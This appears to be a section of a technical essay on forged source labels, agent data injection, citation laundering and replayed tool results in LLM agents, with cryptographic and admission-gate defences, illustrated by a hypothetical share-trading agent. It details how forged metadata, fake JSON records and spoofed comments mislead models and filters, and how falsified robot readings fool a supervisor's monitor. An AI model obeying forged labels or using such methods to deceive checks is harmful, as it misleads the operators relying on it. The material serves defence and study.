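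The label's meaning affected how often the model revealed the credential. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, revealed it in 68.0% of trials with no added label, 83.5% with a label calling the document a trusted reference, and 91.5% with a label stating that disclosure was allowed. The rate was 69.0% with a nonsense label and 67.0% with a label forbidding quotation, so the extra text alone does not explain the rise.

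Other models behaved very differently. In a test with strong pressure to copy, the forged labels raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's leak rate from 0.5% to 28.0%. GPT-5.5 averaged about 1% under the forged labels, and GLM-4.7 leaked the credential in most trials with or without them. Models more often left the credential out when a question needed only a summary. Zhu's paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures come from one artificial task, so they don't show how often real systems leak secrets.

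Zhu also tested the same claim of authority in three places in the prompt. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 15.0% of trials leaked when the claim was in the system's own text, 25.0% when it was in the document's metadata, and none when it appeared as a quotation in the document. With a low setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 87.0% leaked when the claim was in the system's own text and none when it was in either of the other two places.

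Gemini acted on the label only when the system had written it, which seems to be what a defender wants, but it would be a mistake to rely on this. Two runs of another test used the same retrieval software and the same forged "official" label, yet Gemini leaked in none of the 200 trials in one run and in 29.0% of the 200 in the other. Chance can't account for that gap, so the resistance probably depends on some detail that differed between the runs.

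Filters trained on injected commands have trouble with forged source labels, as Rai's detector did with false facts. One model that Zhu used as a detector caught 72.9% of ordinary injected commands but only 2.0% of the forged labels. Another caught all of the commands and 68.2% of the labels.

### Why the tasks differ

The model in Zhu's test must decide whether it may copy a string, which is exactly what the forged label specifies. A forecaster must instead decide whether Harrow has defaulted. That information is in the article's text, and the publisher's name matters only if the forecaster also judges how often that publisher gets such things wrong. Zerhoudi and colleagues hypothesize that models get little practice at this judgement in training, because predicting the next word often requires comparing dates but seldom requires deciding whether a source is reliable. Their hypothesis rests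 on only three kinds of metadata.

The label's position also matters. The source cues that swayed Wang and Saxena's trading agent were in the news sentence itself, which the agent read when it made its decision. If a separate step summarises an article first, the article's publisher field may never reach the model that makes the decision.

This unevenness is a problem for defenders. An "unverified" label helps only if the model heeds it, and there is little evidence that forecasting models would. An attacker who labels a story "verified" depends less on the label, because the story's content can still influence a model that ignores it, as it did under the obscure publishers' names. A model that heeds the label is more likely to believe the story.

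### Text that the model misreads as a field

Suppose the operator prevents attackers from changing the publisher field by having the software set it from a verified connection. The owner of the Harrow shares tells the agent to sell only on reports from one named news agency. Even with an accurate field and a sensible instruction, the model still has to work out, from a single stream of text, where the field ends and the article begins.

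Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, show how that can fail. They divide the data in an agent's context into trusted and untrusted parts. Trusted data, T, consists of values that the tool or the service behind it sets, such as the sender of an email or the author of a comment. Untrusted data, U, is text that outsiders can write, such as the email's body. Write I for the instructions, A for the attacker's text and + for joining two texts together. In every case the attacker can add A only to U. Instruction injection succeeds when the model responds almost as if A had been part of the instructions:

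LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U).

Agent data injection succeeds when the model responds almost as if A had been part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U).

The two equations have the same left-hand side because the attacker has the same access in both cases, but they differ in what the model takes his text to be. An ordinary planted article fits neither equation, since the model correctly reads it as an article. With agent data injection, the model also attributes the article to a publisher that the software never recorded.

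In the researchers' email example, the attacker writes the body of an email to look like the start of a second email from someone the user knows. The mail program stores a single email with the attacker's address as its sender, but the model interprets it as two and attributes the second to the acquaintance. Because the model continues the user's task, a check for a change of task does not detect the attack.

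### Why escaping doesn't restore the boundary

Programmers solved a similar problem with escaping. JSON, a common format for structured data, puts field names and text values in quotation marks. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the software writes a backslash before it, and the parser, the program that later reads the file, treats the mark as an ordinary character. Because the parser applies the same fixed rules every time, an outsider's text can't close its own field and open a new one.

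A language model, which has no such rule, estimates from the whole pattern where one record stops and another starts, and a backslash changes that pattern only slightly. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with several substitutes for the quotation marks and braces that structure JSON, including symbols that no parser would accept. Success ranged from 35.8% to 43.3%, and the properly escaped version did about as well as the others, at 41.8%. Completeness mattered more, since across the six models tested, a fake record with all its parts succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields that didn't form a record.

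The six models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all from the second half of 2025. The tasks were simple, such as saying who wrote the first comment or counting the events in a calendar, and an attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data. On descriptions of web pages, where real agents don't escape anything, success rates ranged from 33.3% to 100%. Newer models may do better, but success rates on JSON varied little across the three companies' models, which suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one company's training.

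Removing every character that could serve as a boundary cut attack success on JSON to between zero and 3.0%, but it also removed characters that web addresses and file paths need. Accuracy on harmless JSON tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, a large loss for a system that constantly reads such data.

The attack also worked on commercial products. A programmer might ask an agent to fix an error by applying only what a project's maintainer recommends in a GitHub discussion. GitHub correctly reports who wrote each comment, but in Choi and colleagues' tests, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook part of a stranger's comment for a separate comment by a maintainer and tried to run the command in it. All three ask the user's permission first by default, but the explanation they gave with the request repeated the mistake, so a user would probably have approved it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have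 acknowledged the researchers' reports.

### Defences built for instructions

To test defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and compared them with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2. The table shows the share of data injections that succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
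|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Screens incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable suffix to each genuine field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
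| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts actions by written policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on values | 0% |

Instruction injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under any of these arrangements. The rate was already 0.2% with no defences added, so it was low mostly because of GPT-5.2's training. With that training alone, about half of the data injections still succeeded.

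The two filters failed for different reasons. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections, which contain nothing that looks like a command. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the agent was still carrying out that request. It flagged 14 data injections for human review, but the stated reason was the injected data in only one, so the other 13 flags would have misdirected a reviewer.

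Randomised field names are a defence that depends on how the model reads the data. The software adds a suffix to the field names that changes each time, and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. On the simple JSON tasks, this cut the attack's success rate to 3.0% or less, and random button labels similarly protected OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser from the web version of the attack. In agents, however, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most of these added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a bank history it was totalling. The agent included the entry even though its field names had the wrong suffix. A forecaster that takes the median of the reports it retrieves could plausibly make the same mistake.

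Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, by tracking each piece of untrusted data through the program and restricting what it could affect. With this version, the agent completed 36.5% of normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. The normal version let through 23.1% of attacks, partly because a programming fault lost track of some untrusted values, so a corrected version might do better. Progent and randomised names kept more than 80% of normal tasks working but let through more than a fifth of the attacks, which is a poor result for an agent with access to money.

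### Fields that carry instructions

Metadata fields can be a means of attack as well as a target. When a framework such as LlamaIndex copies metadata into the prompt, an outsider who can fill in an author or location field can insert text into that prompt. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, report that attacker-written text in the metadata field of an electricity-demand reading steered the explanations that models gave to a grid operator. They call this their softest finding because they don't report the number of trials behind each result.

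Developers can easily overlook this risk because they tend to think of metadata as information about the data, not as more data. If a system scans the body of every article but copies the author's name straight into the prompt, an attacker can still inject text through the author field. Keeping that field out of the prompt prevents this. If the model needs to see a publisher, software can supply a name from its own fixed list instead of passing on the string it received.

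### Citations are not a record of origin

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources, and users rely on the citations to trace where an answer came from. But the model generates citations one token at a time, as it does the answer, and nothing forces the two to come from the same document. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) examines how an attacker can exploit this to get a wrong answer with a citation to a trusted source that doesn't support it, which Guo calls citation laundering. In the Harrow case, the agent would report a default and credit the news agency, even though the claim came from a planted page.

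Guo gave six small open models questions with three sources each. Two sources were genuine and contained the evidence for the correct answer, and the attacker wrote the third. The most effective attack text contained no instructions, but stated the wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia and claimed that the trusted source confirmed it. Getting a model to repeat the falsehood was much easier than controlling which source it cited. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of answers containing the falsehood rose from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers both contained it and cited the trusted source.

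Citations followed superficial features of the prompt. Before any attack, the same model cited the first source in 6% of its answers and the second in 25%. When Guo swapped the sources' labels, so that "S1" marked the attacker's text, the model cited "S1" twice as often as the text that had originally carried that label. This fits Abolghasemi's finding that an authorship label can redirect citations without changing the answers much.

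Guo concludes that models which cite more readily are more vulnerable, but the results only partly support this. The model that rarely cited anything also rarely laundered a citation, but among the other models the relationship is weak. Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of its unattacked answers and had a laundering rate of 9% under the main attack, while the figures for Gemma 4 were 36% and 64%. With 100 questions for each combination of model and attack, small differences mean little, but this one is large and is the opposite of what Guo's conclusion predicts.

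Guo used another model to check whether cited sources supported the claims. It rejected most laundered citations, but also 59% of the citations in clean answers. Many of the latter involved sentences that only named a source and made no claim to assess.

Guo therefore proposes measuring which source the answer depended on. Let Q be the question and S the set of sources. The system reruns the model with source i removed and calculates

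Δ(i) = KL[p(answer | Q, S), p(answer | Q, S without i)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If removing a source barely changes the probabilities of the possible answers, Δ(i) is close to zero. The defence then compares the most influential source with the cited one:

gap = max Δ(i) − Δ(cited).

If the cited source was the most influential, the gap is zero. If the gap exceeds a threshold set on clean answers, the system removes the most influential source and generates a new answer. With three sources, the check alone takes four runs of the model.

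On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the defence cut laundering from 13% to 7% for the attack without instructions and from 13% to 3% for one that openly told the model what to answer and cite. It wrongly flagged 15.2% and 6.4%, respectively, of the remaining answers that had citations. About 40% of the flagged answers became correct after regeneration. The defence worked much worse on models that cite heavily, because their citations often failed to match the most influential source even without an attacker. On these models, a threshold of zero flagged 28% to 45% of honest answers, and a threshold high enough to avoid that detected no laundering.

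The laundering rate is lower if it counts only answers in which the attacker's source had the most influence. Of the 13 laundered answers under the attack without instructions, only five met that condition. In seven, the trusted source that the model cited had the most influence, and Guo's definition counts those citations as honest. The definition is coherent, but in both cases a reader would see a false statement with a respectable source cited beside it.

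The distinction matters when the attacker knows about the defence. He can quote a line from the trusted source, which makes the answer depend more on that source and narrows the gap. The quotation raised the laundering rate from 13% to 21%, and the defence reduced it to 12%. It did not raise the rate under the stricter definition, which stayed at 5%.

An operator investigating a sale of Harrow shares should take the list of sources from the retrieval software's log rather than the model's citations. The log records which passages entered the prompt, and the attacker's text in the prompt can't alter it. It doesn't record which passage led to the sale, and any publisher names it took from the pages themselves may be false.

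## How a source is authenticated outside the text, and what that proves

A retrieval log can record a report's true publisher only if software verified the publisher's identity when the data arrived. The three basic cryptographic tools for this differ in who can produce the proof and who can check it.

### Hashes, shared keys and signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as the 64 characters that SHA-256 produces. Changing one letter of the message gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same string. Suppose the owner's agent already has the hash of the news agency's Harrow report from a place where the attacker can't write. The agent can hash the copy it received, and if the two strings match, the copy is intact. A hash that travels with the report gives no protection against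 an attacker, because the function is public and uses no secret, so he can rewrite the report and attach a new hash.

A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the computation. A match shows that someone with the key made the tag for exactly this message. But the receiver has the key too, so he could have made the tag himself. If the owner of the Harrow shares later accuses the agency of sending a false report, his copy and its tag won't prove to a court that the agency sent it.

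A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. For a message m and a signature σ,

σ = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, σ) = true or false.

Anyone with the right public key can verify the signature, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. Readers can therefore still verify a signed report after it has passed through strangers' hands and spent years in an archive. The public key usually comes with a certificate, a statement linking the key to a name such as a web domain, signed by an organisation that the reader's software already trusts. It isn't enough for the key to arrive with the report, because a forger could have supplied both.

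MACs and signatures both cover an exact sequence of bytes, so even a harmless change in spacing makes verification fail. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a prototype that signs replies from language-model services. The prototype first puts each reply into a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and one way of writing each number, so that sender and receiver hash the same bytes.

Retrieval causes a bigger problem because the indexing program cuts articles into passages, and a signature over a whole article won't verify against a 220-word passage from it. The software has to verify the article before cutting it up, then store the result beside each passage in a field that the article's text can't change. Even then, a verified passage can mislead out of context. A passage saying that Harrow has defaulted may come from a genuine article whose next paragraph attributes the claim to a rival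 and quotes Harrow's denial.

### Who signs what

Internet services use these tools in several ways, which the table compares by who vouches for the data, what the proof covers, and whether a later recipient can still check it.

| Method | Who vouches | What the proof covers | Can a later reader verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS connection | The server with the domain's certificate | Everything sent over one connection | No |
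| DKIM for email | The sending domain | Chosen headers and normally the whole body | Yes, while the public key is available |
| Signed HTTP message | Whoever holds the signing key | The parts the signer lists | Yes, if it uses a digital signature and the reader has the signed parts and the key |
| C2PA content credential | A camera, editing program or publisher | A media file and statements about its history | Yes, unless someone has removed the credential |
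| Town Crier | A protected program on a server | Data taken from a web page | Yes, for a reader who trusts the processor |
| DECO | A verifier who took part in the connection | A statement about a web page | Only by trusting the verifier |

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects connections to addresses that begin with "https". When a connection opens, the server proves that it holds the private key for its domain's certificate, and the two ends agree on shared keys that protect everything they send afterwards. An agent that connects directly to the agency's domain will therefore reject a channel imitator. But because both ends hold the shared keys, the receiver could fabricate a recording of the session, so a recording cannot prove to anyone else what the server sent. When a crawler saves a page to an archive, later readers must therefore trust the crawler's record of where the page came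 from.

*RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, February 2024), a proposed internet standard for signing web messages, notes that TLS protects a single connection, while the path from publisher to reader may include several. A gateway can end the reader's connection and open another to the publisher's server, and whoever controls the gateway can alter the text. The certificate identifies a domain, not an author, so a paid press release on a newspaper's website gets the same protection as the newspaper's own reporting. A look-alike domain can also have a valid certificate.

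DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a domain's mail server sign chosen headers and a hash of the body of each email it sends. The domain publishes the public key in the Domain Name System (DNS). An agent could use this to check an announcement that Harrow emailed to its investors. A saved message still verifies months later if the reader can obtain the key, but domains replace their keys and often withdraw the old ones. The signature doesn't cover the delivery address, so a recipient can forward a genuine message to thousands of people and it will still verify.

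RFC 9421 does something similar for HTTP, the protocol that programs use to request web pages and data. The signer lists the parts of the message that the signature covers, and an attacker can change any part left off the list. To cover the body, the signer puts a hash of it in a header and signs the header. If a developer forgets to require that header, an attacker can change "no default" to "default" without invalidating the signature. The standard therefore requires each application to specify which parts a signature must cover and how the receiver finds the key. It also uses the word "signature" for MACs, so a "signed" message may be one that only the two parties who share the key can check.

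Sysdesign-wiki gives an example from Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which automated visitors identify themselves to websites. The signature covers only the website's address and the address of the bot's operator, and it expires after an hour. That is reasonable for its purpose, but an agent could not tell from a valid signature of this type on a news report whether the report was intact.

C2PA is a standard named after its creator, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) credits it with establishing cryptographic provenance for media. A C2PA content credential is a signed record of what produced an image or video and how it was edited, tied to the file by a hash. A trusted timestamp lets readers verify the credential even after the signer's certificate expires. However, anyone can strip the credential, and websites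 often do so by accident when they resize an image, so a missing credential is weak evidence of forgery. Authenticating a photograph of Harrow's locked gates also doesn't establish why they are locked.

Most websites don't sign the data they publish, so Town Crier and DECO try to prove where the data came from without the website's help. Both were designed with smart contracts in mind. These are programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when a condition holds but can't open a web connection to check whether it does.

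Town Crier runs in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A program in the enclave opens a TLS connection to the website, extracts the requested data and signs it. The processor's manufacturer vouches for which program is running. The reader has to trust the processor instead of the server's operator, but researchers have extracted secret keys from enclaves of this kind.

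DECO needs no special hardware. A verifier joins the client in setting up the TLS connection and holds part of the key that authenticates the website's reply, so the client can't forge the reply alone. The client first commits to what it received. The verifier then releases its part of the key, and the client can prove a statement such as "this page lists Harrow as in default" without revealing the rest of the page. The proof convinces the verifier because it took part in the process, but anyone else has to trust that the verifier and the client didn't collude.

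### A rule for accepting a report

Suppose the news agency agrees to sign its reports. Each signature covers four things together: the content c, the source's name s, the time of issue t, and a sequence number n that goes up by one with every report. The owner's software accepts a report only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Verify(public key of s, (c, s, t, n), σ) = true.
2. The source s is on the approved list.
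3. The age of the report, now − t, is below a limit.
4. The software has not already accepted number n from s.

The first condition stops anyone without the agency's private key from writing a report in its name or altering a genuine one. This defeats the publisher, the attacker who can write metadata, and the channel imitator. The second condition stops an attacker who signs with his own key. A valid signature shows only that somebody signed the report, and anyone can create a key in seconds. For the same reason, the software should take the public key from its approved list, not from the report.

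The age limit stops an attacker from presenting an old report as news. The sequence number stops him from repeating a recent one, which might otherwise look like fresh confirmation or trigger a second sale. The software rejects any report over the age limit, so it only has to remember sequence numbers for that long. The signature must cover both the timestamp and the sequence number, or the attacker could put today's date on last year's report.

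Suppose the age limit is ten minutes. A planted web page about Harrow has no signature from the agency, so it fails the first condition. The same story signed by an invented "Harrow Newswire" fails the second. If Harrow really did miss a payment in 2023 and paid it within a week, the agency's report from the day of the missed payment passes the first two conditions but fails the third. A second copy of this morning's report, arriving three minutes after the first, fails only the fourth. But a false report sent from the agency's own system, or signed with its stolen key, meets all four conditions.

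The rule also lets an attacker withhold messages. If he can delay the agency's traffic, he can let report 5,318 through, which announces the default, and hold back 5,319, which corrects it. The software can notice a gap when report 5,320 arrives, but until then it has no sign that anything is missing. Guan's prototype deals with a related problem in replies that arrive piece by piece. It keeps a running hash, in which H is the hash function and each new value depends on everything before it:

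chain(i) = H[chain(i − 1), hash of piece i].

If someone inserts, removes or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the one the issuer signed, and if the reply is cut short, the final signature is missing. Guan tested this only on simulated services.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies a similar rule to the requests agents send to tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and its basic version requires neither authentication nor a freshness check on these requests. The software puts each request into canonical form, checks it against a policy and a time window, signs it, and verifies the signature. The tool runs only if every check passes, and the request is recorded in a log that exposes later changes.

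Verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, so speed is no reason to skip it. The software rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, repeated and forbidden requests. A fixed rule should reject every request that breaks it, so if even 1% got through, that would point to a gap in the rule or a fault in the code.

Jamshidi and colleagues also give an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds:

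P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ).

Here λ and κ measure the strength of the signature and the hash, T is the length of the time window, and ε is the uncertainty from clocks and network delays. With λ and κ at 128, the first and last terms are each below one in 10^38. The middle term, for replay, is hard to accept because it shrinks as the window gets longer, even though a longer window gives an attacker more time to repeat a genuine message. At best, it bounds the chance that an expired message is accepted because of a clock error. Detecting a repeat inside the window requires a separate check, such as checking the sequence number. The bound also assumes that nobody has stolen the private key, and it does not cover attacks by insiders.

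### Genuine messages in the wrong place

Replay means presenting a genuine but old or misplaced message as if it were current and relevant. Showing the model the date and letting it judge may not be enough to prevent this. In *TRAP* (October 2026), Zhi, Zhang and colleagues tested how agents respond when a real, unaltered tool result turns up in the wrong task. In one example, an agent checks the status of order 1837. The software then delivers that result to a separate task to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837.

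Data can reach the wrong conversation or client without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite a report that LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents, let data from one conversation affect tool calls in another. They also cite a flaw that could cause an MCP software kit to send a correct response to the wrong client.

They tested eight models in three agent frameworks on seven kinds of task. On average, 65% of trials ended with a wrong change to the system's records. This rate differed greatly between models (2% for Claude Opus 5 and 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro) but little between frameworks.

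Two models that resisted injected instructions were still vulnerable to replay. When the researchers added an explicit malicious instruction to the misplaced result, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 never made the error. When they delivered the same result unaltered, DeepSeek made it every time and GLM in 60% to 80% of trials. In a file-sharing task, Qwen3.8-Max rejected every result about the wrong file but acted on every result about the right file that was out of date, already used or out of order.

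The test of freshness labels used GPT-5.5 in the same file-sharing task. The misplaced result was an approval to share a different file. In one condition, the result included fields giving its age, the period it belonged to and the version of the data. In the other, the software removed these fields. When the result was very stale, the agent shared the wrong file in all ten runs with the fields hidden and in six of ten with them visible. When the result was fresh or of intermediate age, the agent shared the wrong file in ten out of ten runs, with or without the fields.

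With so few runs, a difference between ten and six would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so even the modest benefit is uncertain. The experiment made stale results easier to recognize than they usually are, because the age field explicitly called the result highly stale, whereas a real feed usually gives a timestamp that the reader has to interpret. It was harder in another way, because an accurate age label gave the model no reason to reject a fresh approval for the wrong file, so relevance needs to be checked separately from freshness.

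A more direct warning worked better. When the researchers told the model that the approval had been revoked, it made the error in two of ten runs. In one of those two, the model did not mention the revocation in its response.

Zhi and colleagues then moved the check out of the model, in three different ways:

- Call-ID binding lets a result through only if it answers the request that the current task is waiting on.
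- A one-shot ticket lets each result authorise one action at most.
- A world-state epoch ties a result to a version of the thing it describes, and the software refuses the action if that version has changed.

Each method reduced wrong final changes to zero and blocked no legitimate actions, though the tests covered only GPT-5.5, one framework and two kinds of task. With call-ID binding, the misplaced result never reached the model. With the other two methods, the model read the result and still attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of trials, but the software refused to carry it out. A simpler check, which only compared the object's name in the result with the name in the task, stopped results about the wrong object but failed every time a result for the right object arrived twice.

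For the Harrow agent, ordinary code should therefore compare the signed time and sequence number with its own clock and records, because a line in the prompt such as "issued in March 2023" might not stop the sale. The code should also compare the company identifier in the signed content with the one in the question. The four-part acceptance rule doesn't include that comparison, so it would accept a genuine, fresh report about another haulier's default.

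### Data that changes before anyone signs it

A signature protects data from the moment of signing. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) shows what happens when an attacker acts before then. The study used Robot Operating System 2, a common set of programs for controlling robots. Its security layer authenticates and encrypts the messages a robot sends, including the camera images and joint positions that let a supervisor check what the robot is doing.

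Their attacker runs code on the robot's computer with an ordinary user's rights, for instance by hiding it in a software package that the owner installs. He has no administrator access and no stolen keys. His code changes the readings before they reach the security layer, which then authenticates the false readings and delivers them as valid. He also changes the commands the robot receives, so the robot does one thing while its readings describe another.

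The researchers had a real robot arm pick up and place an object 100 times with the security layer on and 100 times with it off. The attack succeeded every time in both conditions, meaning that the robot did something unauthorised while the monitoring display showed the normal task. The fabricated readings also got past an AI-based detector 87% of the time.

The cryptography worked in these tests. The security layer correctly showed that the readings came from the robot's software and that nobody had altered them since, but it couldn't show what the arm had done, which was what the supervisor wanted to know. The study assumes that he has no other trusted way to observe the robot. A separate camera on its own network would have shown that the readings didn't match the arm's actions.

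A news agency has the same weak point if reporters write in one system and a different server signs the finished text. An attacker who can edit the text before it reaches that server can get a valid signature on a false report of a default without ever seeing the key. Signing closer to the reporter leaves fewer places to alter the text, but it also puts signing keys on more machines that he could attack.

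A report is also exposed at the receiving end, between verification and use. Suppose the owner's software verifies a report and saves the text in a database, and the agent reads it from there five minutes later. Anyone who can write to the database in those five minutes can replace the text and leave the "verified" mark in place. To prevent this, the software can store the original signed report and verify it again when the agent reads it, or protect the text and the mark with a single MAC of its own.

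### What a verified report is worth

Before any news arrives, suppose the owner puts the probability that Harrow has defaulted at 0.15. If Harrow has defaulted, the agency reports it in time 60% of the time. If Harrow hasn't, the agency wrongly reports a default 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a report raises the probability to

(0.15 × 0.60) / (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

Now add an attacker who can plant a report that the agent can't distinguish from the agency's. He does so in half of the no-default cases in which there would otherwise have been no report. The rate of false reports rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and a report should raise the probability only to

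(0.15 × 0.60) / (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.505) ≈ 0.17.

The report is now almost worthless, because it raises the owner's estimate only from 0.15 to 0.17. If the agent keeps treating reports as it did before the attacker arrived, it will act on 0.91 instead of the correct 0.17.

More generally, let q be the share of those cases in which the attacker gets a planted report past the checks. Then

P(default | report) = 0.09 / [0.09 + 0.85 × (0.01 + 0.99q)].

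If q is 0.01, the probability is 0.84, and if q is 0.05, it is 0.64. If q is 0.10, meaning an attacker gets through in one such case in ten, the probability is 0.49, about the same as a coin toss. A check that stops most forgeries can therefore still leave a report much less informative than it looks.

Authentication reduces q. Even if it reduced q to zero, the probability would only return to 0.91, because the remaining 9% comes from the agency's own false reports. Authentication limits who can produce a false report but doesn't make a report true, and Guan claims no more than that for his prototype.

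The result also depends on the starting probability. If the owner had put the chance of default at 0.01 that day, a fully authenticated report with the same error rates would raise it only to 0.38. A real agency probably issues false default reports less often than that on quiet days, but the owner would need to estimate its error rate from something other than the signature.

Strict checks also change what silence means. If no report arrives, the probability of default falls from 0.15 to

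(0.15 × 0.40) / (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.99) ≈ 0.07.

Suppose Harrow really has defaulted, but the agency's certificate expired overnight or a slow network delivered the report after eleven minutes. The software rejects the report, and an agent that receives no report concludes that Harrow is safer than it was yesterday. An attacker who can delay messages could cause this deliberately. The software should tell the owner that it rejected a report and why, instead of acting as if no report had arrived.

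### What an operator can use now

Nearly every serious website offers TLS, but content with a signature that survives storage is much rarer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offer. All four have retrieval tools that return sources or citations, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the document collections that models search. The logs don't reveal tampering, and the models write the citations themselves.

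Ansari nevertheless rates retrieval provenance as "currently deployable". The rating means only that vendors sell a basic version, in this case logging and citation, not that they verify where documents come from. The survey relies on the vendors' documentation as of 22 May 2026, so one of them may have added something since, and it covers Amazon's documentation in less detail than the others'.

Anthropic and Google do sign the record of a model's reasoning, so that their servers can detect changes when a developer sends it back later in the same conversation. Google also signs the model's tool calls. In the Harrow case, such a signature could help show that the model ordered the sale, but it would not show who wrote the article that led to the order.

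The more ambitious systems are further from everyday use. Guan's is a prototype, and Bandara and colleagues have only proposed a signed record of origin for web text that agents read. According to ecosyste.ms, Town Crier's public code had not changed between November 2021 and the site's last check in October 2024. Operators who want one of these systems would have to do much of the engineering themselves.

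He can build a simpler version with ordinary tools for the few sources that would justify a trade. His software connects directly to the news agency, the stock exchange and the regulator's filing service over TLS, and checks each domain against his own list. It then writes the domain and the time into a field that the downloaded text can't change, and computes a MAC over both the text and the field. A shared key is enough because the same operator writes and reads the record. The record lets his agent distinguish text that came from the agency's domain from text that merely names the agency, though it wouldn't convince an outsider.

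## Checking items before they enter the context

A record of who published a report has no effect until a program uses it. An admission gate uses the record to decide whether the report enters the context, before the model reads anything.

### From arrival to prompt

A single check on arrival isn't enough, because the report then passes through several other programs and its status can change while it sits in the archive. Suppose a report about Harrow arrives at 9:00 and the agent searches for news at 9:08. A complete admission gate works like this:

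1. On arrival, the software applies the acceptance rule (valid signature, approved source, recent, not a repeat) to the whole report. It stores the result in a record outside the text, with the source, the time of issue and the version.
2. The indexing program cuts the report into passages, links each one to the report's record, and stores a hash of each passage there. Summaries and anything else it makes from the report need the same link.
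3. When the agent searches, the software reads each candidate's record again. Since 9:00 the report may have passed its age limit, the agency may have withdrawn it, or the operator may have stopped accepting the key that signed it.
4. The software drops the candidates that fail, or lowers their rank, and then chooses the best of the rest.
5. Just before it builds the prompt, the software hashes each chosen passage again and compares the result with the stored hash.

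In step 4, the software has to remove passages that fail verification before it selects the most relevant ones. If it selected the five most relevant passages first and then removed the unverified ones, an attacker could fill all five places with pages written to rank highly, and the model would receive no news.

### Dropping an item or lowering its rank

Let s(q, d) be the similarity between question q and item d, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let k be the number of places in the context. Under hard exclusion,

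context(q) = the k items with the highest s(q, d) among those that pass the check.

No amount of relevance makes up for a failed check. Trust ranking is softer. It gives each item a trust value τ(d) and orders the items by a weighted sum,

score(q, d) = w × s(q, d) + v × τ(d),

where w is the weight on relevance and v the weight on trust. The table applies this to a search about Harrow with five places in the context. The similarities are invented, but both pairs of weights come from a real memory store discussed below.

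| Item | Similarity | Trust | Score with w = 0.60, v = 0.15 | Score with w = 0.45, v = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's most relevant report | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.465 | 0.515 |
| Agency's fifth most relevant report | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.315 | 0.403 |
| Planted default story | 0.92 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.414 |

With the lower trust weight, the planted story comes first. With the higher one it drops below the agency's best report but still beats the fifth, so it gets into the context anyway. In general, a planted item p outranks a genuine item g when

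s(q, p) − s(q, g) > v × [τ(g) − τ(p)] / w.

The right-hand side is about 0.18 with the lower trust weight and 0.54 with the higher one. An attacker who knows the question can make the left-hand side large by writing text that closely matches the question. To enter the context, his text only has to outrank the lowest-ranked genuine item there.

Some systems instead multiply similarity s by trust τ, with score = s × τ^α, where a larger α gives trust more influence. If α is 1, a planted page with similarity 0.92 and trust 0.5 scores 0.46 and ranks above a genuine one with similarity 0.55 and trust 0.8, which scores 0.44. If the planted page's trust is only 0.1, it scores 0.092 and ranks below almost any relevant page.

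Ranking trusted items far enough above untrusted ones has nearly the same effect as excluding the untrusted ones, except when a search returns fewer trusted items than there are places in the context. Exclusion then leaves the spare places empty, while ranking fills them with untrusted items.

### Signed documents and insiders

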